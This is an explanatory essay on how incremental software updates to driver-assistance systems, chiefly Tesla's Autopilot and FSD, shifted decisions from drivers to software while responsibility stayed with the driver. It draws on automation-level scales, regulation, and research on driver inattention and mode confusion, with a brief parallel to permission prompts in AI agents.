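# How incremental feature releases shift decision authority from humans to AI: the record of driver assistance and what it implies for AI agents

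## What does it mean for a feature release to shift decision authority?

Driver assistance is software that does part of the driving while a person stays at the wheel. Simple versions keep a set distance from the car in front. The most capable ones steer, brake and accelerate on a highway for long stretches, and some let the driver take both hands off the wheel. Carmakers send much of this software to cars that people already own, through over-the-air updates. These updates can change what the car does and what the driver must do, so the division of work between them can change several times in the life of one car. AI agents are language-model systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or using websites. Their makers also change them after people have come to rely on them.

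Decision authority belongs to whoever in practice selects an action and lets it go ahead. Formal responsibility belongs to whoever must answer for the action under the law, a contract or the product's instructions. The same person usually has both, which makes them easy to confuse. But a manager who signs forty letters a day without reading them is formally responsible for every letter, even though the assistant who drafted them decided what to write.

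Cars with driver assistance offer a plainer case. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes, and its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) quotes the owner's manual of a Ford whose software steers and sets the speed on its own. The manual states that the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care." This makes the driver responsible, but it doesn't specify whether the driver or the software is choosing what the car does at a given moment on the highway.

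A release shifts decision authority when it makes software select or start an action that a person used to select or start. It also shifts authority when a person who could once stop the action in time no longer realistically can.

### Four functions and a ten-point scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In a car, a radar detects the vehicle ahead (gathering), software works out that the gap is closing (analysis), the driver or the software chooses to brake rather than change lanes (selection), and the brakes engage (carrying out).

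A designer can automate each function separately and to a different degree. A blind-spot warning gathers and analyses information but leaves the decision and the action to the driver. Old-fashioned cruise control mostly automates the action, holding the speed the driver picked without detecting traffic.

The model's degrees of automation draw on a ten-point scale that Sheridan developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At the first point, the person does everything. Over the next three, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the person. At the eighth, it informs the person only if asked, and at the ninth, only if its program calls for it. At the tenth,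 it acts without regard to the person.

Most of the examples below, for both cars and agents, fall in the middle of the scale, and the step from "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed" deserves the most attention. The person can still say no after this step, but the system now acts if they say nothing. A daydreaming driver who misses a request for approval keeps the car from acting, while one who misses a veto period lets it move. Requiring approval therefore protects against inattention when doing nothing is safe, whereas a veto only works if the driver is paying attention.

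Critics rightly object that the scale puts everything on one line, as if more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale works best for describing one function at a time and is a poor way to grade a whole product. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. For example, a driver who no longer steers has to monitor the system that does.

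### The SAE levels and the job of watching the road

The car industry classifies systems by that division of jobs. The standard scheme, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. SAE is an engineering society whose committees write voluntary standards.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over when the system cannot go on |
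|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A person on call |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system can drive. A Level 4 system works within set conditions, while a Level 5 system works wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

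Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. A Level 2 system detects and responds to some events, such as a slower car ahead, but the driver has to catch the ones it cannot recognise. SAE International's (2021) chart for a general audience therefore counts people at Level 2 as driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the motto "You drive, you monitor" for Level 2 in its *Levels of Automation*, and describes the system as driving from Level 3.

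At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond when the system signals them to take over. SAE International compares this signal to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they weren't monitoring it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal to give the person time to respond. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, and the person in the driver's seat may sleep.

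Levels 2 and 3 can look identical to a passenger, who might see the same car on the same highway with the driver's hands in their lap. No test could tell the levels apart for certain either, because the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user. The user's behaviour does not change that assignment. In SAE's terms, a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the person expected to take over when needed. SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and they describe the role a person is supposed to fill, which may differ from what the person is doing.

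SAE levels are a poor way to detect gradual change, because SAE rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. A carmaker can send out release after release, each giving the software more to do, and the system stays at Level 2 as long as the company expects a human to supervise it.

A system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather or tasks its makers designed it for. The SAE definitions require Level 3 and 4 systems to detect the limits of their domain and not operate beyond them. They don't require this of Level 2 systems, where the driver judges whether to use the feature. Driver monitoring uses sensors and alerts to check whether the driver is paying attention.

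BlueCruise, the Ford system that the NTSB examined, shows how both work. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, it had two modes, both of which needed visible lane markings. The hands-free mode worked only on certain mapped highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, at up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode worked on any type of road, at up to 113 mph. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze and head position, and the car gave an alert if the driver looked away for more than five seconds straight. In the hands-required mode, a sensor also measured the driver's turning force on the wheel, and the car gave a first warning after 15 seconds without any.

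These sensors detect only physical signs. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts negotiations on vehicle rules that many countries share. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, states that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

### Five ways a release can move authority

A release shifts decision authority most visibly when it adds a capability. If a release lets a car that could only hold its lane also change lanes or stop at traffic lights, the software takes over a part of driving that the person used to do, at least while the feature is on. Companies announce such releases, and owners notice them.

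A release can also remove a confirmation step, where the system waits for a human to approve an action, without changing what the product is able to do. In AI agents, this step is the permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one specific action, such as deleting a file. An agent that shows a prompt before every command is at "acts if approved". If an update lets it run a class of commands without prompts, it moves to "acts and informs" for that class, or further if the user never reads the log.

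Widening the operating domain lets software do the same things in more situations. Ford's hands-free mode, for example, depended on detailed maps from an outside supplier. If a company adds roads to such a map, the same software takes over steering from drivers on more journeys. How much authority shifts depends on how much people drive on the added roads, which feature lists don't record.

A release can also relax the check on the supervisor. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car checked both the driver's gaze and steering force. In its hands-free mode, it required steering force only at the start and relied on gaze after that. If an update moved a driver from the first mode to the second on the same road, the software would select the same actions as before, but the driver's hands would be further from the wheel and fewer lapses would trigger a warning. Whether this shifts authority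 depends on how people behave under the looser check, so research on inattention and mode confusion (a user's mistaken belief about which functions are active) is directly relevant. UNECE expects that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

Last, a release can change a default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. On the Mach-E, automatic emergency braking came on at every start, so a driver who wanted it off had to switch it off on each trip. Most people leave most settings alone, so changing a feature from opt-in to opt-out can shift more decisions to the system than adding a capability that few people try. Regulators take defaults into account. UN Regulation No 171 forbids systems that let drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit, and it requires the car's current maximum speed to drop automatically when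 the limit falls below it.

One update can make several of these changes at once, and each can also be reversed, as when a company adds a prompt or tightens its monitoring. Release notes are an uneven record of how authority shifts over time. They reliably announce new capabilities but may give a changed alert interval only one line or leave it out.

### One lane change, four arrangements

Authority over a single manoeuvre can shift a long way without any change in who is responsible for it. For example, a car in the right-hand lane of a highway may be closing on a slow lorry.

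At first the driver does everything. She notices the lorry, checks her mirrors, decides to overtake, signals and steers left.

In the next arrangement, the car's software takes over one of the four functions, carrying out the manoeuvre, but she still selects it. UN Regulation No 171 calls this a driver-initiated manoeuvre and requires an explicit command from the driver, without a prior request from the system. If she does nothing, the car stays behind the lorry.

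Now the software selects the manoeuvre. It detects the lorry, picks the left lane and displays a proposal, which she approves or ignores. This is a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the "acts if approved" point on the scale. The regulation requires the system to have a justifiable reason for proposing the manoeuvre and to give the driver enough time to confirm it. Even after she approves, the system must not start the manoeuvre if the target lane is obstructed or the reason no longer applies. She now reviews the system's plan instead of making her own, but the system still does not change lanes if she doesn't respond.

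In the last arrangement, the car signals that it is about to move left and does so unless she stops it. For this system-initiated manoeuvre, the regulation requires only that the system does not detect her as disengaged and that she has "sufficient notice to react". She can still override the car at any moment by steering or braking, but it no longer needs her agreement. If she is looking straight ahead and thinking about dinner, the gaze camera does not detect her as disengaged, and the car changes lanes without any human having decided that it should. Tesla has introduced much the same sequence of changes to its customers' cars through software updates.

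The system is Level 2 in all three automated arrangements, and UNECE says responsibility "remains with the driver" whether the driver or the system initiates the manoeuvre. Its reasoning is that a Level 2 system assists the driver and never replaces them, so no responsibility passes to the system. By that logic, even a lane change that software selects, times and begins counts as assistance.

The same regulation does distinguish in one place between manoeuvres the driver initiates and those the system initiates. The system's makers must design it to follow national traffic rules when it initiates a manoeuvre, but it need not ensure compliance when the driver initiates one, because she chose it. The driver bears the blame in both cases. This compromise seems defensible if she can catch the system's bad choices in time, and much weaker if she cannot.

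Governments have struggled to settle the final step. The 2024 text named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their detailed requirements blank. An amendment then deleted the references to them because nobody had yet proposed how to approve such manoeuvres and the wording could be misread, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A later draft restored them, and the responsible UN working party adopted it despite a reservation from Norway. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Norwegian representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, in which the human no longer has to watch.

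## How did driver assistance take over more of the driving through updates?

In three and a half years, Tesla went from requiring drivers to order each lane change to letting the car change lanes unless they cancelled, largely in cars they already owned. It then extended the software to handle traffic lights and turns at junctions, and more recently it has relaxed the checks on whether the driver is watching. Outsiders can follow most of these changes one at a time because Tesla attaches notes to its updates and hobbyist websites archive them.

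Autopilot is Tesla's basic driver assistance, and Autosteer is the part of it that steers. Navigate on Autopilot, a paid extra, follows a route along highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more expensive package that also drives on city streets. All of these are Level 2 systems, so the driver has always had to watch the road while using them. The Cybercab, in the last row of the table, is a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

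| Release | Who decided before | Who decides after | Check on the driver that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosteer, October 2015 | Driver steered | Software steers within the lane; driver orders lane changes | Warnings to hold the wheel |
| Version 8, September 2016 | Driver steered on off-ramps | Software steers through highway interchanges | The same warnings, plus a lockout after three ignored |
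| Navigate on Autopilot, October 2018 | Driver chose when to change lanes | Software proposes; driver confirms | Confirmation of each lane change |
| Optional confirmation, April 2019 | Driver confirmed each lane change | Software, unless the driver cancels | Hands on the wheel |
| Traffic-light control, April 2020 | Driver chose when to stop and go | Software stops the car; driver decides when to go | Confirmation at every light, even a green one |
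| Traffic-light control, June and October 2020 | Driver confirmed at green lights | Software drives through some green lights | Confirmation at the remaining lights |
| FSD Beta, October 2020 | Driver turned and changed lanes in town | Software, for selected owners | Hands on the wheel |
| FSD Beta, November 2022 | Driver, for buyers outside the test group | Software, for any North American buyer who asks | Hands on the wheel, but no minimum driving score |
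| "Supervised" label, March 2024 | Software | Software | The label changed nothing |
| FSD 12.4, May 2024 | Software | Software | Mainly the cabin camera, in place of steering force |
| FSD 13.2.9, 2025 | Software | Software | Camera, more tolerant of brief glances away |
| FSD 14.2.1, December 2025 | Software | Software | Camera, but no warning for texting in some traffic, according to Musk |
| Cybercab, September 2026 | A human driver, as in any taxi | Software | None |

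### Steering and lane changes, 2015 to 2019

In October 2015 Tesla sent out software version 7.0 over the air, which could steer its cars using the camera, radar and other sensors it had been fitting for about a year. Fehrenbacher (2015), in *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features*, reported that Tesla had shipped 60,000 cars with the necessary hardware. The download took about an hour, and owners who had not already bought an option package could unlock the steering for $2,500.

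Tesla's Autopilot software held the lane and matched the speed of traffic, but the driver still ordered every lane change by tapping the indicator stalk, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the release a beta and advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "just in case". In the same remarks, quoted in IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves* (2015), he predicted that cars would eventually have no steering wheels or pedals and said he thought full autonomy might take three years.

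In practice, drivers could leave their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Tesla restricted this in September 2016, a few months after a driver using Autopilot died in Florida. Krisher and Durbin (2016) reported in *Tesla update halts automatic steering if driver inattentive* that if a driver ignored three warnings, Autosteer would switch off and stay off until the driver parked. The three warnings had to fall within one hour, according to the car website The Drive. Musk had told reporters that most incidents involved veteran users who had grown overconfident. Some of them would ignore several warnings in a row and then switch the system straight back on, which the lockout prevented.

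The same download also let the software do more of the driving. Earlier versions had required drivers to turn Autopilot off on off-ramps, but the new one steered through highway interchanges by itself and could move around a slow vehicle that was partly off the road. Owners could not install the stricter attention check without the new driving features. In March 2017, Tesla widened the operating domain again by raising Autosteer's top speed to 80 mph (Fortune, 2017).

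Tesla meant Navigate on Autopilot to make its own lane changes from the start, but held the feature back for more validation and released a weaker version in October 2018. Electrek's *Tesla releases demo of Navigate on Autopilot with details on the rollout* documents the release with the company's full announcement. The car suggested a lane change, either to follow the route or because the next lane was moving faster, and the driver confirmed it with the stalk. Owners could set how readily the car suggested overtaking, from "Disabled" through "Mild" and "Average" to "Mad Max".

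Tesla said in the announcement that the confirmation step let it "ensure that drivers are paying attention at the exact moment they need to". But in the same post, Tesla said future versions would let customers waive the step.

Less than six months later, owners could set "Require Lane Change Confirmation" to "No", according to Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019). The car would then show a notice on its screen and change lanes unless the driver cancelled with the stalk or the touchscreen. Owners could also choose to be alerted by a chime and, in newer cars, a vibrating wheel. The car still had to detect hands on the wheel before it changed lanes. This setting moved the car from "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed" on the ten-point scale.

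Tesla supported the change with some evidence. Drivers had covered 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot and accepted more than nine million suggested lane changes, but only about half a million miles of testing, under 1% of that distance, had the confirmation turned off. Tesla reviewed the moments when drivers took over and found the two versions comparably safe "when used properly". That condition weakens the finding a good deal, because the confirmation step existed to catch drivers who were not paying attention, and a comparison limited to proper use leaves them out. The announcement contained no crash figures.

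By default, drivers still had to confirm each lane change, according to *Navigate on Autopilot*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. Tesla let owners turn confirmation off in a settings menu, and that single choice replaced a decision at every later lane change.

### Traffic lights in 2020

Tesla repeated the pattern with traffic lights, this time in about five months. Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.12.6* (2020) preserves the release notes from 24 April. With the new feature on, the car slowed for every traffic light it detected, including green ones, and stopped unless the driver pulled the stalk or pressed the accelerator. Tesla told owners that the system would be conservative and would slow down often at first.

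This was tiresome for drivers, and stopping at a green light can be risky because the driver behind may not expect it. But if a distracted driver did nothing, the Tesla would not enter the junction. Others objected more to the feature's existence than to its design. The NTSB had recommended that Tesla limit where Autopilot could operate, after the system failed to respond to hazards in at least three fatal crashes. Transport Topics' *Tesla Rolls Out Feature Designed to Detect Stop Signs, Traffic Lights* pointed out that the release went against this advice.

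In June Tesla let cars follow another vehicle through a green light without confirmation from the driver. Around the start of October it began to let them do so without a vehicle in front, at least where the path through the junction was straight. A stop line on the car's display turned green to show that the car would continue. The driver still had to confirm if the car was already stopped at the light when it changed. Electrek's *Tesla pushes new software update to enable cars to automatically drive* (2020) compared the rollout to that of automatic lane changes, where Tesla had also required confirmation at first, gathered data from customers' cars and then dropped the requirement.

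If the driver did nothing, the car stopped at a green light in April, but by October it might drive through. Tesla did not make this change everywhere. In its manual for Iceland, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla tells drivers to press the accelerator at every junction, whatever colour the light is. A function with the same name can therefore be at different points on the scale in different countries.

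### City streets and the FSD Beta

With FSD Beta, Tesla skipped the confirmation stage and limited the number of users instead. It sent the first release to a small early-access group on 20 October 2020. The car now made left and right turns, changed lanes off the highway, chose which way to go at forks in the road and steered around obstacles. Teslascope's *Release Notes* archives Tesla's warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and not become complacent.

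By January 2022 the group included 53,822 US cars, and by November over 100,000 owners had taken part. Until then Tesla had admitted people partly on their Safety Score, its own rating of how carefully they drove. The Express Tribune's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022) reported that on 24 November 2022 Musk opened the software to anyone in North America who had bought it and requested it from the car's screen. Silicon UK's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Open To All North American Drivers* (2022) noted that this included drivers without a high score. The change mattered even if the software stayed the same, because Tesla no longer selected the people supervising it for careful driving.

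Authority also moved back to drivers at times. The first FSD Beta release included a function called "rolling stop", which let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's filing, lists seven conditions for this, including that the owner had enabled the function, that the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Many human drivers do much the same when nobody is around, but Tesla had made it a standing option across a whole fleet.

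Tesla met NHTSA about the rolling-stop function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. It told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it had acted "proactively", though it decided only after those two meetings. The function had been in use for 15 months, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it. Tesla then disabled it through an update, so no owner had to visit a garage.

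In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA's concerns included cars driving straight on from a turn-only lane and, once again, not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). That December Tesla also recalled Autopilot because its checks on driver attention were weak.

Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software with version 2024.3.10 on 30 March 2024. It replaced "Beta", according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised* (Stumpf, 2024). *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla made the change after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the software could do. The new name described the driver's job more accurately but did not change it.

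The underlying software had changed more. The notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.3.10* (2024) describe a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced over 300,000 lines of explicit code for city driving. The rolling stop had been a named function with written conditions, so Tesla could describe it to a regulator and switch it off. Behaviour that a network learns from video has no named function or written conditions, which presumably makes it harder for anyone outside the company to find out what the car will do.

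Tesla has since adopted one name that suggests more automation and another that suggests less. In 2026, FSD version 14.3 changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. In Europe, the company renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The "Self-Driving" wording can be awkward. According to one of Tesla's manuals, if a driver keeps ignoring prompts to hold the wheel, the screen displays "Self-Driving temporarily disabled" and the driver has to steer for the rest of the trip.

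### Looser checks on the driver

For years Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. Owners called the resulting alerts the "steering wheel nag", and Tesla set out to remove them (Electrek, 2024).

FSD 12.4, from May 2024, made the cabin camera the main check on driver attention. The notes in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.9.5 (FSD 12.4)* (2024) limit this to times when the camera has a clear and continuous view of the driver's eyes. Drivers no longer had to keep pressure on the wheel, but the car now measured where they were looking, which is arguably better evidence of attention because a person can rest a hand on the wheel while reading.

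A year later Tesla relaxed the camera check itself. FSD 13.2.9 no longer warned drivers about some brief glances away from the road. Tesla left this out of the release notes, and owners discovered it by driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's Autopilot software, then confirmed the change and called it "much needed". Under the old settings, a driver who adjusted the navigation or changed a song could get a "strike", and Tesla could suspend FSD for up to a week after repeated strikes.

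Musk gave a safety reason and a commercial reason for relaxing the checks. Drivers were switching FSD off to use the touchscreen and then switching it on again, which he considered more dangerous than a short glance with the system running. This is plausible, and Tesla could test it with the data it reviews on when customers take over. Musk also told investors that having to watch the road "reduces the value somewhat", and that Tesla would "gradually lighten up on that" every few weeks or months. So he was planning a series of small releases that would each require a little less supervision from the driver, with the eventual goal of letting drivers sleep at the wheel.

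The next step was to allow texting at the wheel. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said this was what people really wanted to do, and that the company would allow it within a month or two if the safety statistics looked good. On 4 December, an X user asked whether FSD 14.2.1 permitted it, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). In its Model Y manual, Tesla told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features and warned that the camera would detect them.

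CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) interpreted Musk's permission to text as meaning that Tesla would not warn the driver or shut FSD off, and stressed that the company was not accepting liability. A driver who texted therefore remained fully responsible but no longer got a warning. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that people had assessed these systems on the assumption that a human was helping to drive, so those assessments no longer apply if the human does something else.

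The evidence for a 2026 change is weaker than for the 2025 case, in which a Tesla executive confirmed the change. *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented* (Basenor, 2026) reports that Tesla altered its driver monitoring in a spring 2026 update without mentioning it in the release notes. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and the admission in its headline is based on posts by an owner and an independent tracking service. The article is also inconsistent about which version changed what.

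Basenor also described a documented upgrade in FSD 14.3.3, from June 2026, that was supposed to reduce unnecessary alerts by tracking eyes better in poor light and behind glasses. A more accurate camera should produce fewer false alarms, so alerts can become less frequent without a looser standard. But an owner who notices only that there are fewer alerts can't tell whether the tracking improved or the standard loosened.

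TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reported that by August 2026 some owners were using FSD for that share of their trips while remaining legally in control. The software now chooses most of their turns, stops and lane changes. These owners also have the most to gain from lenient camera monitoring, and they spend the most time relying on it.

### Hands-free driving at GM and Ford

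General Motors (GM) released Super Cruise in the Cadillac CT6 in 2017. From the start, it let drivers take both hands off the wheel, but only on divided highways that GM had mapped in advance. An infrared camera tracked whether the driver was facing the road. Ford followed in 2021 with BlueCruise, which it sent by update to F-150 pickups and Mustang Mach-Es already sold with the right hardware.

Both companies later expanded their systems. GM's initially covered roughly 130,000 miles of road in the United States and Canada, and in 2022 the company announced an expansion to 400,000 miles that would include some undivided highways. Both companies also moved from lane changes the driver requests to lane changes the car starts by itself, much as Tesla had.

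GM, Ford and Tesla moved in a similar direction but differed mainly in what they settled first. GM and Ford chose the roads and installed the driver-monitoring camera before they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla told drivers to hold the wheel but let them judge where Autosteer was suitable, and it made the camera its main check for FSD almost nine years after the first release. Outsiders can also count the miles on a map, so they can notice an expansion more easily than a loosening of the camera's checks. A map does not guarantee safety, however, as the fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated show.

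### Cars without a driver

Tesla used a new vehicle, the Cybercab, when it put a car without driver's controls into commercial service. It began running a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors, so a passenger has no wheel with which to override a lane change. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable federal safety standards, and NHTSA wanted to know how far this depended on treating some standards as inapplicable to such a car.

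Owners of ordinary Teslas cannot yet use unsupervised driving. In October 2026 Elluswamy told investors that it would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that owners would add their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, which the company manages, and that the cars would drive unsupervised only where that service already runs. The service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, kept to low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area its cars still carried safety drivers.

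Tesla's FSD (Supervised) drives almost anywhere but needs a person to watch it. The company's Robotaxi service can operate without that person in most of its cities because it stays on a small set of easier roads. More than a decade of updates has given the software in owners' cars nearly every decision in a trip, but owners still have to supervise it. In July 2026 Tesla promoted FSD with a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family and run errands. Osmonbekov pointed out that she too has to monitor the road and be ready to take over.

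## Why do drivers stop watching and lose track of what the car is doing?

Updates have left many owners with the main job of watching software drive and stepping in when it goes wrong. People do this job badly, as researchers knew long before carmakers sold partial automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial control rooms, where engineers had automated routine operation and kept a person on hand for emergencies.

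Bainbridge argued that engineers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One such task is monitoring. She drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

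Operators must also take over when the automation fails, but their skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver whose car stops steering in a bend has a second or two to take over.

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. When an over-the-air update improves a car's software, the owner tends to get a page of release notes instead of more training.

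Pilots told NASA something similar. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes the agency's finding that cockpit automation became harder for people to monitor as it came closer to being foolproof. But a highway offers more to look at than a control panel, and driver assistance makes mistakes more often than a well-run plant does, so road studies are needed to tell whether Bainbridge's argument holds for cars.

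### How mode confusion arises

Inattention is only half of the problem. A driver can be wide awake, looking straight ahead, and wrong about which functions are on.

Losing track of automation had also caused deaths in aviation. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its crew unknowingly put it into a descent mode that left the engines idling. One of the three ways to enter that mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot apparently did this without expecting the mode to change. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

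Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated trip that included an aborted takeoff. About two-thirds did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines, and only four managed the automation without error. Afterwards, some could accurately describe which modes had been active, so they had the knowledge but had failed to use it in time.

A person who is confused about the mode of a simple device has to do something wrong before any harm results. If automation can change modes by itself, the same confusion can lead to harm even when the person does nothing.

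In cars, the confusion often starts with controls that serve several functions. The scroll wheels on the 2020 Tesla Model 3's steering wheel set the speed and following distance and operate the central screen. Turning one also counts as proof that the driver is present. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, filmed drivers using these wheels and could not reliably tell from the video which function a driver was using.

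Drivers can also lose track of what the car is doing when an input cancels some functions and leaves others running. On the 2017 Volvo S90, the cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead can run alone, but lane centring works only when cruise control is on. Volvo calls the combination Pilot Assist. Lane centring can also become temporarily inactive, such as when lane markings are poor or the driver steers hard enough, and a small steering-wheel icon then turns from green to grey.

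Suppose a driver is using both steering assistance and speed control in a car of this kind and swerves slightly to miss a pothole. The swerve turns off the steering assistance but not the speed control. The car continues at a steady 65 mph, which feels the same as before, and on a straight road it may stay in its lane for several seconds. If the driver takes the steady speed as a sign that both functions are still on, they will expect the car to steer through the next bend, but it won't. US regulators have examined crashes that followed accidental steering overrides.

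An update can then change the rules the driver has learned. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening during an experiment in which researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent two Volvo S90s to volunteers. During routine maintenance in June 2017 and July 2018, a dealer installed software updates that the researchers had not requested. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the updates but gave little detail about what they changed.

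A researcher who knew the cars drove them on a familiar route of about 60 miles. Lane centring now stayed on almost continuously, including in tunnels and curves where it used to drop out. In November 2023, more than five years after the second update, Volvo representatives told the team that drivers could also now steer more forcefully before lane centring went inactive.

This change was probably an improvement because it reduced accidental cancellations. But a driver who had learned that a firm nudge of the wheel switched the steering off could now give the same nudge and find the software still steering. People who study these systems for a living had missed the change, so it is hard to blame ordinary owners for missing it.

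Volvo described the 2018 update online. Its page for US owners covered only how the car behaved after the update, while its Canadian page let owners compare the old and new warnings.

Some drivers are unsure which assistance features their own car has. Many misjudge their vehicle's automation, so Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, examined how people learn which features they have. Novakazi et al. (2025) reviewed earlier research in which drivers believed that a level of automation was off when it was on, and in which some misunderstood the system even though the display gave them the information. Few studies test what owners understand before and after a particular update, which is a serious gap given how often carmakers now send updates.

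Even experts can lose track of what the car is doing. A human-factors researcher who recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes and problems with driver training. Because the researcher was the only driver, the study shows that a specialist can run into these problems but not how common they are.

Drivers also take time to work out which mode the car is in, just when they need to watch the road. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers looked at the road for shorter stretches and kept glancing between it and the instrument cluster, perhaps to find out what the system was doing.

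### Attention over weeks of use

Overreliance usually takes time to develop, so a short test drive may not reveal it. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

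According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers at first behaved with Pilot Assist much as they did when driving manually, with little or no difference, but after a month they were more than twice as likely to disengage from driving as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, Reagan said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). Cruise control alone did not have this effect, which suggests that automated steering matters more than automated speed.

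The 2024 study added two groups to these ten drivers. One group drove before either Volvo update, one between the two, and one after both. The table gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent on distractions such as phones, screens, food and grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
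|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

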